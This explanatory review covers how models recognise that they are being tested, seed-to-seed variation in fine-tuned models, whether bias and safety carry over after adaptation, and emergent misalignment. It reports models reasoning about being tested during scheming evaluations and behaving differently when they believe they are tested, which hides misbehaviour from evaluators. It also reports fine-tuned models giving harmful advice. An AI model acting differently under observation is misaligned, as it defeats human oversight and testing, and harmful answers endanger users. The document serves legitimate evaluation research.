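*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. Its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

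The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best. Unexpectedly, every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. Style might similarly bias a model that judges the quality of answers.

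Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test. A model may answer correctly when asked but never consider the question while it works. Some models do raise it unprompted. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of runs that involved scheming (the covert pursuit of a goal). Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting remarks probably underestimates awareness, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

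Structural tests can also look for signs that a model distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the neuron activity of six models, and it separated test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. But *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that such scores depend heavily on the researcher's choice of prompts, and that different prompts rank the models differently.

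A model that seems aware it is being tested may only be recognising the test's format. Nayan and colleagues examined how well 37 open models could tell tests from real requests. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714 on a set of chats, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used prompts in which both tests and real requests could appear either in benchmark format or in casual language. The AUROC of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is practically guessing, because it had mostly been recognising the format. Within a model family, instruction tuning raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, a larger gain than that from a tenfold increase in size, so adaptation can change how well a model recognises a test.

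Nayan and colleagues also tested whether describing the context in a prompt changed models' behaviour. With the original wording, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. The averages show that a sentence about the context can change a safety score by about a third. They do not clearly support the paper's conclusion that benchmarks overstate how safe models are in use, because the models became about equally cautious whether the prompt mentioned a grader or a real situation.

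A small calculation shows what recognition can do to an inference from test to use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it takes it to be a test. It recognises 80% of test cases as tests, but also mistakes 20% of real cases for tests. Then

misbehaviour in the test = 0.2 × 10% = 2%

misbehaviour in use = 0.8 × 10% = 8%

The test understates the problem by a factor of four. If a model behaves worse when it classifies the situation as unreal, the test overstates the problem instead. To correct the figure, a tester would need to know how often the model recognises each situation and how it behaves when it does. None of the measurements above gives both for a model in actual use.

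A tester can run an invariance test by adding or removing signs that the model is being tested and checking whether its answer changes. She can also base her cases on real conversations. But she can vary only the signs she knows about, and the model may pick up others. One such sign could be the wording of sentences made from a CheckList template, since few real customers write that way.

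## Why can models with the same score behave differently?

A training program gives any new layers random starting weights and shuffles the training examples, and both choices affect the final weights. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so developers can repeat a training run with only the seed changed. The resulting models often get nearly the same test score but behave very differently on inputs unlike the test questions.

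### A hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of the smaller BERT on MNLI. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and went through the same examples three times. They differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

Each MNLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", but a premise that somebody lives in Carrollton leaves open whether they have a house there.

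McCoy and Linzen had earlier built HANS, a test of three shortcuts that a model might learn from MNLI, together with Ellie Pavlick.

| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
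| Constituent | Any complete grammatical part of it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each shortcut, HANS also includes pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. A model that always follows a shortcut scores 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it doesn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across the 100 copies.

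| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, lexical overlap gives the right answer | 93 | 98 | 96 |
| HANS, lexical overlap gives the wrong answer | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| – subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0.0 | 66.2 | 19 |
| – passive ("The senators were helped by the managers", "The senators helped the managers") | 0 | 4 | 1 |
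| HANS, subsequence gives the wrong answer | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, constituent gives the wrong answer | 3 | 24 | 13 |

One copy got every swapped sentence wrong and another got two thirds right, though their MNLI scores were at most 1.2 points apart. All 100 copies scored at least 93% where lexical overlap gives the right answer, so the better ones were not simply rejecting every hypothesis. Every copy failed on passives, and most also did badly on the subsequence and constituent shortcuts.

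An ordinary test set can easily fail to reveal such a difference. Suppose 40 of 10,000 test items are swaps. A model that gets all of them wrong scores only 0.4 percentage points lower than one that gets them all right, and small chance differences on the other items can make up for that.

The copies also agreed on most individual MNLI items, with any two giving the same label to 93.1% of them on average. If two models with 84% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would agree on less than three quarters of the items. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items and wrong on the same 526, which together make up 72%. Some of the 526 probably have incorrect labels. This agreement doesn't show how the copies would behave on kinds of sentences that MNLI rarely includes, though it might have reassured a developer that they were interchangeable.

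### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem a general name. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Write P for that source and ℓ for the loss on one example. The expected loss of a model f is then

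R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input from P and Y its correct label. If R_P(f) ≈ R_P(g), the developer has no reason to prefer f to g. But in use, the inputs may come from another source, P′, on which f does much worse than g. Training and test data from P cannot reveal this.

A model can also fail because its training data is misleading. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did help predict the label, so any model that made the best use of the data would rely on it, and retraining on the same data would not help. When training is underspecified, by contrast, a better model may fit the data equally well, and which one the developer gets depends partly on luck.

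In their language example, D'Amour and colleagues studied gender stereotypes. They pretrained the larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then measured how much each model's ratings changed when "a man" replaced "a woman" in pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a nurse is walking". If a model rates the pair 0.8 with the woman and 0.6 with the man, the gap for nurses is 0.2. For each of the 100 models, the researchers calculated the correlation between these gaps and the share of women in each profession in the US.

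The gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on the stereotype far more than others. Yet all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, which measures the correlation with people's ratings. These scores were only weakly related to the gender correlation, so a developer could not have found the models that relied less on the stereotype by choosing the highest-scoring ones.

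The medical example is a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times with different random starting weights and tested the resulting models on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data. Accuracy, measured by AUROC, varied more between the models on these photographs than on the standard test set. There were only 287 of these photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and results from small samples vary more. But a statistical test suggested that sample size did not easily explain the difference.

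Two of the ten models also differed in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them have the disease. The two models were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. A hospital that used the new camera could get different risk estimates depending on which of the two models it used.

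### Pretraining, fine-tuning and failed training

McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, and they expected that repeating the pretraining too would produce more variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) made this easier to study by providing 25 copies of the smaller BERT, each from its own pretraining run. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their five larger BERTs on MNLI, 20 times each, and all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. But on HANS and many other stress tests, models from the same pretraining run tended to score more similarly than models from different runs.

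The five pretrained models differed even before fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on StereoSet, which checks whether a model prefers sensible completions of a text to nonsensical ones and whether it favours stereotypes. The models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points. This was wider than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

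Fine-tuning also adds variation on ordinary tests, especially small ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. The variance in accuracy was 18.22 on RTE and 12.83 on COPA, or standard deviations of about 4.3 and 3.6 points. The paper found no seed that was better across tasks, including 42, which is popularly believed to be a good seed.

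Some runs instead go wrong because the training program fails to reduce the loss. Devlin and colleagues had already seen this with the larger BERT on small datasets. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) traced the failures to gradients that almost vanished in the lower layers early in training. Those layers then hardly changed, and the model did no better than one that always gives the most common answer.

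One cause was a missing correction in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In its standard form, Adam multiplies the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This is about 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000, so the correction makes early steps much smaller. Devlin and colleagues' recipe left out the correction. Mosbach and colleagues restored it, trained for 20 passes instead of three, and compared the two recipes over 25 seeds on development data.

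| Task | Original recipe, average (standard deviation) | New recipe, average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

With the original recipe, the average score on RTE was below 53%, which a model would get by always giving the more common answer. Many researchers had blamed the variation in scores on the small size of such datasets, but the number of training steps mattered more than the number of examples. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples from larger datasets, but for as many steps as on the full data, the variation fell almost to its usual level.

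Better optimisation does not remove all the variation. Even among successful runs on RTE, models with almost the same training loss differed noticeably in accuracy on development data. Better optimisation would probably not have prevented McCoy and colleagues' result either. None of their 100 runs failed on MNLI, and they used the smaller BERT, for which Mosbach and colleagues found no such instability. McCoy and colleagues suggested other remedies, such as training data that covers more kinds of sentences, or models with a stronger built-in tendency towards the right generalisation.

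### How many runs does a tester need?

If a defect appears only in some runs, a tester who examines a few may miss it. Let q be the share of runs that have the defect and n the number of runs she tests. If the runs are independent and her test always detects the defect, then

probability that all n runs look fine = (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one run in five has the defect. The probability that five runs all miss it is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. This falls to 0.055 with 13 runs and 0.044 with 14, so a tester needs 14 runs to bring it below 0.05. Rarer defects require far more runs.

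| Share of runs with the defect | Runs needed to bring the chance of missing it below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

A clean result from a few runs proves little. By the same formula, even if 45% of all runs had the defect, there would still be a 5% chance that five runs were all free of it. If the test detects the defect only half the time, the tester has to replace q with q/2, and a defect that occurs in one run in five then requires 29 runs instead of 14.

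The runs must also be independent at the stage of training where the defect arises. Suppose the defect comes from pretraining and affects one base model in five. A tester who fine-tunes a single base model 14 times will miss the defect with probability 0.8, because either all 14 copies have it or none do. To learn about defects from pretraining, she needs several pretraining runs, which are much more expensive than fine-tuning runs.

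### Does the variation shrink in larger models?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that pretraining becomes more consistent with scale in some respects, but it does not show that differences in behaviour disappear, partly because a model's average loss can be very stable across training runs while its answers vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the loss of a model with 300 million parameters over five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation was only about 0.008 when both the starting weights and the order of the data changed, and nearly the same when only one changed.

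van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, looked at individual answers. They studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly consistent across runs, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. They measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

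At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden spikes in their loss during training.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the runs at each size to compare predictions of the next token. For two models with probabilities p and q, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence

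KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

where the sum runs over all tokens s. If one model gives two possible tokens 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. It is zero if the models agree completely.

Early in training, the models' predictions became more alike as they learned how common each token is. The predictions then diverged sharply when the models began to use context, even though every model was still improving. Later they slowly became more alike again, faster in larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. But predictions of rare tokens ended up further apart than before training. Larger models may therefore make more similar predictions on ordinary text and still differ on unusual words.

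Scale can also make a particular ability more reliable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the top attention layer and output layer of two Qwen2.5 models with random weights and retrained each model with 80 seeds. When MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, made up 10% of the training data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least about 25%, the level of guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored roughly 25% or higher.

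But runs of the larger model also split into two groups when the data contained less MMLU material. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes and the smaller one for two, so size may not explain the whole difference either. Their results are also relevant to the debate about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. If the chance of success rises gradually with size, a researcher who trains only one model at each size may still see a jump when an unlucky run is followed by a lucky one at the next size.

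The largest model in these recent experiments still varied considerably after fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach a Qwen model to reason in Greek. The model has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. They trained one version three times, changing only the random seed.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
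|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was wider than the effect of any single change to the data or training recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had written down. Part of the drop for seed 43 may be due to missing answer lines rather than worse reasoning. The first and third runs had almost the same average score, but one omitted the requested answer line three times as often as the other. Other behaviour hardly differed between the runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, typically for 132 to 152 words.

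Three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Taking 4.4 as correct, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many runs a comparison of two recipes would need. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points at the 5% significance level, the number for each recipe is about

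n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / Δ)²

This gives 11 runs each for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 each for 3.2 points. They could not afford either, and experiments that include pretraining cost even more. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group has pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but has not released the checkpoints.

These studies used different tasks and kinds of randomness, so their figures do not form a trend from small models to large ones. D'Amour and colleagues' work on images also suggests that whether larger models vary less between runs depends on the test. They compared an ordinary image model with a larger one pretrained on far more data. The larger model's standard deviation between runs was lower on pixelated images (0.8 points, compared with 2.4) but higher on low-contrast ones (1.9 points, compared with 0.8). They repeated all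 of the ordinary model's training but only the larger model's fine-tuning, so the comparison is not exact.

### Testing only the model that ships

When customers use one fixed model, a developer can largely limit testing to that model for as long as it stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues write that a stress-test result describes an individual model, not its architecture or training method. If a company's model handles swapped sentences well, its customers are not affected by other copies that fail on them. The company doesn't have to train 13 more models, but it does have to test swaps on the one it ships, because it can't tell from the MNLI score how well that model handles them.

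Retraining weakens the reply because each new model has its own chance of a defect. Suppose a company retrains its model from the same base every three months, and one run in five produces a certain defect. The probability that at least one of the year's four models has it is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, even if the data and the code never change. The company therefore has to repeat its stress tests for every version. Checking that accuracy has stayed the same is not enough, since all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' copies would have passed that check. A small update to the existing weights may preserve more of the old behaviour than a new run, but the company can only find out by testing the updated model.

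The reply also doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which of two training methods is better. If she tests one model from each, the first may handle swaps better, but a different seed could reverse the result. She needs several runs of each method to compare them.

Extra copies can help test a single fixed model. A tester can run several copies on unlabelled customer messages and read the ones on which the copies disagree. Disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, two copies of the larger image model disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary test images and on 25.3% of images that showed objects in unusual settings. This method cannot find mistakes that all the copies share, such as BERT's failure on passives.

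## Do tests of the base model hold after adaptation?

Developers could do much less testing if results for a base model also applied to every system adapted from it. Bommasani and colleagues claimed that defects, at least, carry over to every adapted model. Even if they were right, a model adapted from a base model that passed its tests could still be defective, because adaptation can introduce new defects.

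One reason to expect inheritance is that training may leave alone whatever it does not reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a prompt x and a response y, the ideal result is

p_adapted(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward, β grows as the penalty gets weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model continues "The surgeon took off" with "his" 80% of the time and "her" 20% of the time. If both continuations earn the same reward, "his" stays four times as likely. To make them equally likely, the reward for "her" would have to be higher by log 4 / β, or 1.39 / β. Training for politeness doesn't create this difference, so in theory the bias remains. Real training only approximates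 this result, and changing one behaviour can affect others.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

Most tests of inheritance concern social bias. Researchers measure bias in the base model (intrinsic evaluation) and in the finished system (extrinsic evaluation), and check whether the two are correlated.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, did this with word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Their intrinsic measure was WEAT, which compares word vectors. For a word w, a list A of career words and a list B of family words, it uses

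s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where a and b run over the two lists. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If "brother" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the career words and 0.3 with the family words, s is 0.2. WEAT adds up s over a list of male words, subtracts the total for female words, and divides the result by a standard deviation.

One of the finished systems identified whom a pronoun refers to. It counted as biased if it did worse on sentences that go against a stereotype, such as one with a female farmer. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and counted as biased if they did better for some targeted groups than for others. To get many levels of bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made the word vectors more or less biased, either by changing the mix of sentences in the training text or by moving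 the vectors after training. They then trained a new system on each version.

No relationship between WEAT and the system's bias held across all the tests. On the pronoun task, the two had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but none for fastText. They had no overall relationship on English hate speech, and no positive correlation for gender bias in Spanish under any condition. The direction of bias could also depend on the embedding method. Before any changes to the vectors, English systems built on fastText had 10 points higher precision for hate speech against men than against women, while those built on word2vec had 4 points lower precision for men.

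Later work suggests that the choice of test data explains part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT words taken from the task's own test data. The correlation became moderate to high on the pronoun task but stayed close to zero on hate speech. On the pronoun task, a performance gap of about 0.1 in F1 remained even where WEAT was zero. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with bias in the finished system when both used the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measurement used a different one.

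In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) deliberately changed the bias of a foundation model, the smaller RoBERTa, before fine-tuning it on two tasks.

| | Guessing occupations from biographies | Detecting toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Over 400,000 biographies, 28 occupations | Just under 130,000 comments, 50 terms for groups of people |
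| Bias in the base model | Preference for "she" or "he" with each occupation | Negative words predicted after each term |
| Bias in the finished system | How often it recognises an occupation in "she" biographies, relative to "he" biographies | How often it flags harmless comments that mention a group |
| Correlation between the two | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Correlation of the finished system's biases with and without pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |

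For occupations, they measured the base model's bias by filling in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". Suppose RoBERTa gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.3, but 0.2 and 0.6 when the occupation is hidden as well. The bias towards "she" is then

log(0.6 / 0.2) − log(0.3 / 0.6) = 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79

The last row of the table suggests that the correlations of 0.43 and 0.59 have a cause other than inheritance from the base model. A model with random starting weights ended up with much the same pattern of bias about occupations as the pretrained one, so it must have learned the pattern from the biographies. Web text and biographies both associate nurses with women, and a model can learn this from either.

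Removing bias from the base model's word vectors hardly helped. The finished system was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography, however much bias Steed and colleagues removed. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio between the two recognition rates. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as debiasing had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

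Pretraining did matter when the fine-tuning data did not mention a group. After Steed and colleagues removed all comments mentioning the group terms from the toxicity data, the model without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09), but the pretrained model kept it (0.93). Their fine-tuned RoBERTa classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Models fine-tuned on cleaned data therefore still need to be tested for biases that may come from the base model.

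### Bias in prompted models

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so a base model's biases might carry over more reliably. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues tested this in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) on four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. The models read sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and chose which occupation the pronoun referred to. If a model chooses "carpenter" in 70% of sentences with "he" and 40% with "she", its bias for carpenters is 30 percentage points. The researchers first measured bias by comparing the probabilities the model gave the two occupations, then measured it again with instructions or solved examples in the prompt.

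Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 for every model. On a set of questions about other groups, it was at least 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Biases before and after instruction tuning also correlated closely, at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

The correlation can be high even if the amount of bias changes. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. The average bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when it received instructions. A developer could have learned from the base model's results which occupations to worry about, but not how much. The two measurements also used the same sentences and nearly the same task, and *Choose Your Lenses* found that such similarity tends to produce a stronger correlation. Sivakumar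 and colleagues do not claim that the base model's bias causes the bias after prompting.

A prompt can even reverse a bias. Sivakumar and colleagues put false statements that contradict a stereotype, such as "all carpenters are women", in front of the question. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the correlation changed from 0.98 to −0.62, but for Falcon it was still 0.87. A developer who changes the base model therefore has to test such a prompt again.

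The link is weaker when the finished system has better evidence. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, studied how eight recent models treat Chilean surnames. In one test, a model saw only a surname and divided 100 points between higher- and lower-status outcomes, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In the other, it scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships or legal aid. The applicants' profiles differed only in surname.

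Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet it scored applicants with either kind of surname practically the same. In five of the eight models, including this one, the effect on decisions was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. The correlation between the two tests was 0.20, but with only eight models this estimate is very imprecise. By the usual formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the relationship could be strong. The results for individual models are better evidence than the correlation that an association need not affect a decision. However, each profile gave the model four kinds of relevant evidence, and a surname might matter more in an application with less information.

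### What post-training keeps and adds

Most companies adapt a chat model, which has already been through post-training. Some biases from pretraining persist through that stage. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how much expertise models showed when answering different groups of people or writing about them, and found that instruction tuning raised the scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) computed weight changes that reduce bias in pretrained Llama and Mistral models. The same changes reduced bias in the instruction-tuned versions, so the bias probably took a similar form in both.

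That paper concluded that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base would be essentially unbiased too. Other evidence contradicts this. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) classified 17.8% of its test cases as biased for the pretrained Olmo-3-7B and 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The biases it rated as deep usually favoured the same answer as the pretrained model, while the shallower ones more often came from the fine-tuning examples.

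Post-training can also make a model much easier to mislead. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. When a model could answer a question without the cue, adding the cue changed its answer 5.3% of the time before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% afterwards. Testing only the pretrained model would have greatly underestimated the problem in the fine-tuned one.

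The result also depends on how bias is measured. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews studies in which instruction-tuned models often express less open bias, though implicit bias may persist. One of these studies found little prejudice when a text named a person's race but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English, particularly in models trained on human feedback. Retesting with direct questions about race may therefore show an improvement that users do not experience.

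Reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, can also inherit biases from their base models. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama favoured words about achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

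The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama differed in the same way. Christian and colleagues also trained new reward models on identical data and found that the difference was surprisingly durable. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but reward models are supposed to represent the preferences of the people who compared the responses. Some of what they reward evidently comes from the base model instead, and using them to train other models can pass it on.

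### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, found that even ordinary, harmless training data can weaken it, though less than harmful data does. According to *SafeTune* (2026), other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open models and with LoRA.

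In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how large and how stable the effect is. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general-purpose sets of instructions and answers, each with 14,624 pairs and no questions about safety. They repeated each run with five seeds and then sent the models 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of them than the originals did.

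The size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed.

To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage, so the new content or style of the answers seems to matter more than the training process itself. However, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to versions that are named as the pretrained ones. A pretrained model may fail to fulfil an unsafe request because it is bad at following instructions. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, part of the increase may reflect better instruction-following rather than weakened safeguards.

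### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, to write code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

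How often it happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives Betley and colleagues' rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions but 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. It also describes their most informative control, in which they presented the same faulty code as material for a security course and the harmful answers to other questions largely disappeared. Learning to write faulty code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, because the code's apparent purpose also mattered.

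Other groups have reproduced the effect in many models, using wrong advice, rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and data in which each example looks innocent. Domingues and colleagues report that a single rank-1 LoRA update can be enough to produce it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

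Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on faulty code or bad advice can make a model give misaligned answers. One explanation is that the model learned from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of author, and this fine-tuning makes it more likely to imitate a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. It identifies a pattern of neuron activity that was present before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%. These results come from only one model.

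A rival explanation is that some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour, making it harmful. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies across questions, and that they could use a model's neuron activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Tests on the base model might therefore help to show where to look for misalignment after fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues consider it an open question which explanation is right, because the evidence for each comes from different data, models and training methods.

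The measurements also have problems. In most studies, another language model scores each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so moving an alignment score from 31 to 29 can change whether the answer counts as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues also point out that a model may give bad answers because fine-tuning has made it less capable, and that many studies use fewer than ten questions.

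The EMERGE benchmark was built to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Each fine-tuned model is not tested on items about the subject of its training data. For example, a model trained on insecure code is not asked for malware, because a bad answer there would not show that the problem had spread. Control models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, so the test prompts alone do not explain the harmful answers.

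Evaluators must also decide whether to count refusals as answers. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent responses, of which 60 are refusals and 10 are misaligned. Its misalignment rate is 10% if refusals count and 25% if they don't. Domingues and colleagues count them for behaviours such as dangerous content, where refusing is a good response, but leave them out for behaviours such as hallucination, where a refusal contains no claim to check.

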